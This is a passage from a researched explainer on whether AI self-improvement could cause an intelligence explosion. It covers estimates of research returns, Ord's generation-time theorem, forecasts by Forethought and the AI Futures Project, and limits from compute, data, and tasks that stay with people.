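A 90% credible interval is the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model and the data are right. All three central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1, and it barely excludes them. For reinforcement learning, the interval runs from a loop that fades quickly to one that accelerates very rapidly.

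The published estimates are not all independent evidence. Ho worked on both this study and the chess study, and both used the same method for their poorly documented fields. Several of the published figures are also based on computer vision.

### Why the figures could be too high

While researchers were improving AI software, companies were buying far more chips. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on the extra compute. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If the stock of chips had stayed the same, as it would in a software intelligence explosion, r might have been lower.

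In a second calculation by Ho and Whitfill, r falls above or below the threshold depending on what counts as research effort. They looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. The training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. If only staff count as research effort, r is about 1.3. If compute also counts, with the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, r is about 0.96.

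They also calculate that, under one simple assumption about how researchers and compute work together, holding compute fixed would cut every estimate of r to a third of its value. Even the figure for language models would then be about 0.6. Whether research depends on compute that much is still disputed.

The model may also exaggerate how much progress extra researchers would make. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times within a few years. The model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though researchers, human or artificial, would need longer than that to finish their first experiment.

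### Why they could be too low

Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training and better software tools for the model to use. If these improvements have added a lot, AI has improved faster than the estimates assume, and r is higher.

Counting papers can also make r too low. Language models borrowed an important technique, residual connections, from computer vision, so researchers in that field contributed to progress without appearing in the count. If this wider group grew more slowly than the group that Ho and Whitfill counted, the same progress took less extra effort than they thought. The error could go the other way if the uncounted researchers were the faster-growing group. Engineers who train models but never publish are missing as well. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors, which is what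 the 2024 study used. It has the same problems.)

### More researchers or better ones?

Another uncertainty could push r in either direction. Efficiency gains translate exactly into a larger workforce only if A measures how efficiently an AI system runs, but existing estimates for AI mostly use the compute needed for training. When training takes less compute, a company can train a more capable system, but this doesn't let it run more copies of the same one.

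To keep the model simple, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could understate the effect of efficiency gains, because even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one brilliant researcher can. It could also overstate the effect, since nobody knows how much extra research a given gain in capability provides. Ho and Whitfill note that if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly in the past, which would lower r.

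Ord calls what the standard model describes a "labour explosion", because the number of researchers explodes but their intelligence need not change. He considers it something of a lower bound, since artificial researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive. This is a good reason to think the model leaves out a source of acceleration, but it doesn't address the model's omission of experiments and waiting times.

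### Knowing r is not enough to know the speed

Even a perfect estimate of r would show only whether progress speeds up. How sharply it speeds up depends on λ minus β, which can vary widely between laboratories with the same r. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.4, almost the same as in Chan and colleagues' example, but λ minus β is 0.2 instead of 0.39. Progress therefore takes about 31 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

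It is hard to separate λ from β using past data. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data show only the ratio of the two rates, which is r. Erdil and colleagues found that effort and productivity in the American economy rose so closely together that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would. They could not rule out, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that λ was zero, meaning that extra research effort had made no difference.

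The λ of 1.40 in the worked example is a reason for caution, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that values above 1 are unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still roughly right. If it is, the example's claim that progress would accelerate is more reliable than its figure of 17 months.

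### When AI does only part of the research

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. At present people and AI share it, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partial automation. They check whether a small improvement, after one pass through the feedback loop, leads to a larger one.

They use elasticities to do this. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

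return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

- **Return to research** is r again. It is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from a lasting 1% increase in research effort, where effort now includes people, AI and compute for experiments.
- **Response of research effort to AI capability** is how much more research a company gets done, in effect, when its AI becomes 1% more capable. If AI handles only a few minor tasks, this number is small.
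- **Response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency** is how much more capable an AI system becomes when efficiency rises by 1% and the company trains it with the same amount of compute.

The condition follows from Jones's equation. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%, and better AI then raises research effort by s per cent, where s is the product of the two responses. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ × s per cent, while the growing difficulty of ideas lowers it by β per cent. Growth speeds up if λ × s is larger than β, or equivalently if r × s is above 1.

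Under full automation in the simple model, a 1% gain in efficiency gives exactly 1% more research effort, so s is 1 and the condition is again just that r is above 1. Before full automation, s can be much smaller, because people and experiments still account for much of the work. If r is 1.4 but a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, the product of r and s is 0.7, and progress can't sustain its own acceleration. To do so, s would have to be above about 0.71. Progress could still accelerate with r at only 0.8 if s was above 1.25, which might happen if more capable AI was worth much more than extra copies.

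The response of research effort to AI capability is the hardest of the three to measure, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Under some simplifying assumptions, it equals the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI, multiplied by a measure of how much the AI's quality matters relative to the number of copies. Companies don't publish that share.

It looks easier to estimate how much capability improves with algorithmic efficiency. If a better algorithm has the same effect as more chips, researchers can use the well-studied relationship between training compute and capability. But the two aren't always interchangeable, since some algorithms, such as the transformer, help only when there is enough compute to use them.

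Any of the three numbers can change over time. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. However cheap that stage gets, the total cost can never fall below half of what it was. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the product might be above 1 for a while and then drop as the part that AI can't improve makes up more of the cost.

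### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates two kinds of progress that most of this work combines: capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable. This implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

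A software intelligence explosion then requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes very cheap at the tasks it can do, but the tasks left to people still slow progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of artificial labour over more and more tasks. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

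Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the falling cost of running a model that reaches a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions, which is closer to the quantity in the theory than training efficiency. He divides the rate of improvement by the growth of staff at leading AI companies and gets a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). He measures capability by the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and gets a return of 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns have to be above 1 for self-improvement to speed up.

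The capability figure of 3.45 depends on assuming that the time a task takes a human expert determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a good research question may take an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of programming, so the figure could be much too high. The model also leaves out the compute that artificial researchers would need for experiments and training, and includes only the compute needed to run them.

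Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

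## How fast could it go, and could anyone tell in advance?

The equations in the last section model progress as a smooth curve, with every small improvement immediately speeding up research. In practice, a better algorithm helps only after somebody has tested it, trained a new system with it and put that system to work. Toby Ord calls the time this full cycle takes the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he shows that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, a much harder condition to meet than those in smooth models.

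### What smooth equations leave out

In the standard model, dA/dt = kA^p, capability reaches infinity on a definite date whenever p is above 1, even if only slightly. Ord first checks how much this depends on the choice of formula. Suppose capability follows any smooth rule dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the gains from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

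t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular, meaning capability becomes infinite at a finite date, if this total is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1. If f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so capability eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord thinks AI research could follow the second rule if each artificial researcher became slightly more productive as their total number grew, but such growth is a rare exception in smooth models.

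It becomes the normal case once each turn of the loop takes time. Ord compares AI development to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe it well, but the steps in AI development can last for months.

### Ord's theorem

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability that they bring. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

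- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof has three cases. If only finitely many turns fit into a period, and each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite at the end. If infinitely many turns fit but the gains add up to a finite total, capability rises by no more than that total. If both conditions hold, capability passes every level before the period ends.

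This is why ever larger gains are not enough for capability to reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose each turn takes six months and each new system has the square of the previous system's capability, starting from 10. The next three systems score 100, 10,000 and 100 million, and after five years the score is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. That is still finite, because only ten turns have taken place. The same holds whenever turns have a minimum length. But a loop that adds just 1 each turn does reach infinity in a finite time if its turns shorten fast enough.

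Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which most studies report. In the squaring example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at six months. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but it can't show that growth will reach infinity in a finite time.

Whether capability reaches infinity in finite time is also a poor guide to danger, as two of Ord's examples show when the turns are measured in years. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability never reaches infinity in finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, which reaches infinity in about a century. But if both start at 1, capability in the first exceeds 10^600 in just over two years, while in the second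 it has risen only to about 70 after fifty years.

### A floor under the generation time

Ord illustrates the Zeno condition with a simplified version of Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. In this version, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the computers they are speeding up, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, and the whole series takes four years.

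Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because the researchers have to build and test something each time.

| Doubling | Months needed, no floor | Finished after | Months needed, one-month floor | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| Third | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| Fourth | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
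| Sixth | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 |
| Seventh | 0.375 | 47.6 | 1 | 48.5 |
| All the rest | ever less | 48 | 1 each | never |

The two processes are identical for almost four years. At month 48, the one without a floor reaches infinity, while the other is 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on, the process with the floor doubles every month, which is steady exponential growth at 24 times its initial rate.

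The minimum generation time depends on the loop. In Ord's examples, it takes decades to develop a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, months to develop better training methods, and seconds to write a better scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The very short loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements if nobody changed the model inside it. Ord therefore thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. This is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't prove, but it is plausible, since even a very clever researcher has to wait for experiments to finish.

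### From human pace to a plateau

If each turn improves capability by a fixed proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

- Phase 0: People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and the turns get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- Phase 2: The turns can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
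- Phase 3: Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

If later systems also made a larger proportional improvement each turn, instead of a fixed one, growth in phase 2 would stay faster than exponential.

Intelligence explosions could end at very different levels, and none has to come close to perfect intelligence. The highest possible ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict chaotic events far ahead. There may be lower ceilings set by the energy and matter in one solar system, by silicon chips, and by neural networks. Training data could also run short, especially for skills that people don't write down, or the process might stall early because of some weakness in the first system. A ceiling would help prevent an explosion only if it were low, since one a million times above the starting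 point wouldn't slow phase 1.

### Can companies train new systems faster?

The time it takes to train a new system from scratch could limit how fast AI improves. For the best systems in early 2025, training took about three months. Tom Davidson examined this possible limit in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When researchers make training twice as efficient, a company normally uses the gain to train a more capable model, but it could instead train an equally capable one in half the time.

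Davidson's rough central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. One more doubling would allow training runs to be half as long, so the whole loop would become twice as fast after six doublings instead of five. Retraining would therefore make the acceleration about 20% slower without stopping it.

Retraining would cause a longer delay if full automation came suddenly, before companies had shortened their training runs. Using a simple model that begins with a 100-day run and software improving about ten times as fast as today, Davidson found that capability reached infinity after about 16 months, compared with 5 months without retraining. Reaching that point in less than ten months required extreme assumptions.

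Ord's floor rules out that infinity, because reaching it would require training runs to shrink to nothing. But the floor makes much less difference earlier on. In the last section's example of a laboratory that speeds up, efficiency doubled nine times in about 17 months. If each turn brings one doubling and no turn can take less than a month, the nine doublings take about 18 months, but the pace levels off at 4.5 times its starting value and never becomes ten times as fast. With a three-month floor, the same nine doublings take about 29 months.

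### How big and how fast?

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size and speed of a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its stock of compute then stays fixed. The outcome depends on four uncertain quantities:

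| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The room for improvement is their version of Ord's ceiling. As software gets closer to it, r falls steadily to zero, so even a process that speeds up at first will eventually slow down. They ran the model many times with values from these ranges and got the following probabilities:

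| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth of progress | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more compute in a recent year. Three years separated GPT-2 from the model behind the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of total progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

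Their middle value for r depends heavily on judgement. They began with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They doubled it because better training produces AI researchers that are more capable as well as ones that need less compute, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy gains on ever larger sets of chips, and to 1.2 because other easy gains would be gone by the time AI took over the research. Lowering it by another fifth would have put it below the threshold of 1.

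They call the room for improvement an even bigger uncertainty. They estimated it by comparing AI training with human learning, then guessing how much more efficient human learning could be. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. But holding compute fixed probably makes the estimate too low. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because they used more favourable values for r and the room for improvement.

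The AI Futures Project, the group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, has described faster outcomes. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI fully automates coding, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a faster explosion than *AI 2027* forecasts at roughly 20%. They also mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

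The AI Futures Project's later forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions and learning from experiments. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more compute. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the speedup fades and further progress requires more chips.

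With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that he trusted the model less on the speed of an explosion than on when it might start. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated the model to include the time needed to train new systems, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast explosion.

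Ord's theorem doesn't refute these forecasts, because none of them requires capability to reach infinity. Ten years' worth of progress in one year would fit easily into his first two phases. But the theorem does give a reason to ignore the last part of any curve that goes to infinity, where the model assumes turns shorter than any laboratory could achieve.

Ord's own doubts about an explosion are more about where progress comes from. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, he said self-improvement probably wouldn't set one off, though he found the possibility credible. Self-improvement could be very fast if AI research mostly means making small changes and keeping the ones that work, but harder if progress depends on rare creative ideas, which he thought AI systems had not yet shown they could produce. He couldn't rule out that AI powerful enough to take over the world would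 arrive within nine months, but his median date for it was 2038. Progress could also become dangerous without an explosion, as in his example of a constant tenfold speed-up.

### What measurements can and can't show

Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on every future turn of the loop. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the standard model, a rising growth rate means that p is above 1 and the measure will become infinite in a finite time. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would be about 300 times as high after a year and would never become infinite. The growth rate could also stop rising in the fourth month. The first three measurements fit all of these futures, so a forecaster must assume something about later growth to choose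 between them.

Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He also recommends watching how the returns change and how far generation times could fall. He suggests governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

Even if the standard model is exactly right, small errors in p matter when p is near 1. Suppose two laboratories each take 4.5 months for their first doubling, but p is 1.05 in the first and 0.95 in the second. The first four doublings take 17 months in the first laboratory and 19 in the second, and a thousandfold improvement takes 39 months and 53 months respectively. In the model, the first laboratory reaches infinity 11 years after the start, and the second never does. Nobody could reliably tell them apart early on with present data, because Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models is many times wider than the difference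 between them.

This is less of a problem for prevention than it sounds, because the next thousandfold improvement matters much more than whether the curve ends in infinity. People at both laboratories would have to deal with that improvement on a fairly similar schedule. Measurements are also more useful when returns are far from 1. If r were 3, rough estimates would be enough to show that the loop was speeding up, though not how long it would continue to do so.

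The start of an explosion could also look like ordinary progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop in which a better AI system speeds up research only after a delay. In this model, progress reinforces itself only if the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which progress gets harder is above 1, which is close to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived. If the ratio is only slightly above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow so slowly from one cycle to the next that nobody would notice at first. Fast progress doesn't prove that the ratio is above 1, because a company can also speed up by spending more money or hiring more people.

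The delay also limits how fast the effects of an early improvement can grow. However much research a company does, the growth rate is at most ln(R)/τ, where R is Burtsev's ratio and τ is the delay. With a ratio of 2 and a delay of six months, the effects can double at most once every six months. To go faster, the company has to raise the ratio or shorten the delay.

Burtsev ran the model from one starting point with different strengths of feedback. With weak feedback, human-level AI arrived after about 21 years and superintelligence 53 years after that. With the strongest feedback, human-level AI arrived after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. Nobody has measured how strong the feedback is, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. But stronger feedback shortened the second interval far more than the first, so a forecast could be roughly right about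 when human-level AI will arrive and still badly wrong about how soon superintelligence will follow.

### Choosing what to measure

Two people can disagree about whether the same progress is speeding up because they measure it on different scales. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord points out that the choice of scale matters less when asking whether a quantity will grow without limit by a certain date, because if it does, so does its logarithm.

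However, some measures can reach infinity after only a modest improvement. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It will then complete about half of the tasks that take six and a half hours. If the chance falls to 1%, it will complete about half of 69-hour tasks, and at 0.1%, about half of 693-hour tasks. If it never makes a fatal mistake, the task length at which it succeeds half the time becomes infinite, although its reliability per hour has risen only from 90% to 100%.

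One of the most widely used measures of AI progress is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of computer tasks that a system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project expects the time horizon to "eventually shoot to infinity", because at some point AI will outperform people on tasks of any length. Ord agrees that it could, but this would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours, so the test can't measure much longer horizons.

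Efficiency is an imperfect measure too. Even with unlimited compute, today's training methods might not produce a system that excels at work with no clear way to score the answers. A time horizon measures how long a system can work, not how quickly it can build a successor. A company that tracked only the time horizon could see it shoot up without an explosion. It could also miss an explosion if the time needed to build each successor was falling while the horizon rose at its usual rate.

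## Might the process limit itself?

An intelligence explosion might not happen even if nobody tried to prevent it. AI research needs chips for experiments, data for training, some work that only people can do, and time for each step to finish. If any of these ran short, millions of artificial researchers might achieve little more than thousands would. Chan and colleagues call such limits frictions and list them alongside the diminishing returns represented by r. They think an explosion could overcome them, but describe the evidence as mixed and partly indirect.

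### Chips for experiments

If the number of artificial researchers at a company doubles every few months while its stock of chips stays the same, each researcher can run fewer experiments. Progress then depends on whether more thinking can make up for the lost experiments.

Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Extra researchers could replace some experiments by designing the rest more carefully, or by rejecting bad ideas before testing them. Two inputs are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, like buses and bus drivers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Substitutes have a σ above 1 and complements a σ below 1.

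In a standard formula, research effort F depends on compute K and labour L, here with equal weights:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If K stays at 1 and only the number of researchers grows, research effort rises as follows:

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | just under 2 |

If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that r is above 1 still applies.

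To estimate σ, they collected figures on staff, wages, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, so they could see how the companies' mix of the two responded.

They did the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. When they treated all research compute alike, σ came out at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. On this assumption σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would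 mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

Both answers are open to doubt. If the calculation with raw compute were correct, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the result, but it did. The raw-compute result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, gave a σ well above 1, but another way of calculating prices lowered it to 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies complements.

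The calculation with large experiments rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although the calculation depends on how that number changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but with estimates this far apart, it's hard to be confident that it did.

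The main reply to the compute argument is that small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is equally informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But the switch to smaller tests gives only a one-time gain, so to keep speeding up, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues find further improvement plausible, since researchers can already make some predictions from very small models.

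In practice, the stock of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if compute and researchers are complements, progress would probably continue at a pace limited by the growth in chips.

### Methods that work only at large scale

Chips also affect how much a good idea helps. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM,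 gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gave about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain if every doubling counts equally.

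So some of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains the same design on more compute each year. The company's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

The figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The study also covers training only up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress from training models to reason through problems. But the transformer's growing advantage appeared in the experiments themselves, and it makes past software progress a less reliable guide to what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

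Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to a million still leaves capability at 10,000.

They also suggest a reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If they had to work with a fixed stock of chips, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested how much progress this would bring. The fixed stock could also be large, and a leading company could still use any new method that works at the scale it has already reached.

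### Where feedback is slow

Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, new internet text will probably appear too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People can write more training examples, but may struggle to write useful ones for systems more capable than they are.

In mathematics and coding, companies have partly solved this problem by training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research also suits this method, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster. In biology, the model may have to wait for cells to grow, and the result may be ambiguous. A judgement about whether a policy will work could take years to check.

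How much a data shortage would slow the loop also depends on which data matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of internet text probably gives a one-off gain, but that for a long time AI could help create new problems for models to train on. Data therefore seems to be a weaker limit on AI research than on AI's ability to do everything else.

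### Ahead at AI research, behind elsewhere

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by distinguishing two kinds of capability. *Narrow* capability is what an AI system needs to improve algorithms, and *broad* capability is what it needs to do useful work in the wider economy. Only narrow capability affects the feedback loop, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while each efficiency gain added less than the last to its ability to run a hospital or manage a building project.

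They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could solve old problems in mathematics and advance computational chemistry, while less tidy fields progress slowly.

This would limit the economic effects of an explosion more than its dangers. Computer security is among the fields where software provides fast feedback, so an AI system could become very good at breaking into computers while remaining poor at most jobs. Progress in a few fields could also spread to others. If AI researchers found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, the shortage of data in other fields would matter much less.

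### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI may improve some parts much faster than others and cause the kind of growth spurt described earlier. If training depends on two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their costs add together, the efficiency A of the whole is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second part a hundred times as efficient and leaves the first alone, A rises to 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99, which is not quite double. Most of the gain comes early, since the first doubling of A₂ raises A by 33% and the fourth by only 6%. A growth spurt can therefore look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

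A part can also have its own limit. If the low-level programs that run a model use 50% of a chip's capacity, improving them can at most double their efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Extra spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' results come from one run on one problem, so they illustrate what a growth spurt looks like but give little evidence of how common growth spurts are.

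Progress could resume after a spurt if AI later learns to improve the part that limits the whole. In the example, also raising A₁ a hundredfold would make the whole a hundred times as efficient as it was at the start.

### Tasks that stay with people

Some research tasks might resist automation for a long time, such as choosing which questions to work on. Tadepalli derives the most research a company could produce if it had unlimited AI labour for every other task:

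maximum output = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is what the company's human researchers would produce without AI, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Here σ describes how well research tasks can replace one another. If σ is 0, they can't replace one another at all, and a company whose people still do 10% of the tasks can produce at most 10 times what they would produce without AI. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. If people do only 1% of the tasks, the limit rises to 100 times when σ is 0 and about 130,000 times when σ is 0.61.

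So tasks that AI can't do always impose a limit, but the limit keeps rising if the share of such tasks keeps shrinking. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which several fields of research speed each other up and economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

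Their model doesn't establish that AI will take over tasks that fast. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest. In Tadepalli's simulations, remaining human tasks were the only thing that prevented an explosion in 7% of runs, compared with 37% for slow efficiency gains. The 7% may be too low, since it depends on his questionable use of task length to measure difficulty.

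### Work that has to be done in order

More researchers can speed up a project only if they can divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to lower a factory's cost of making robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

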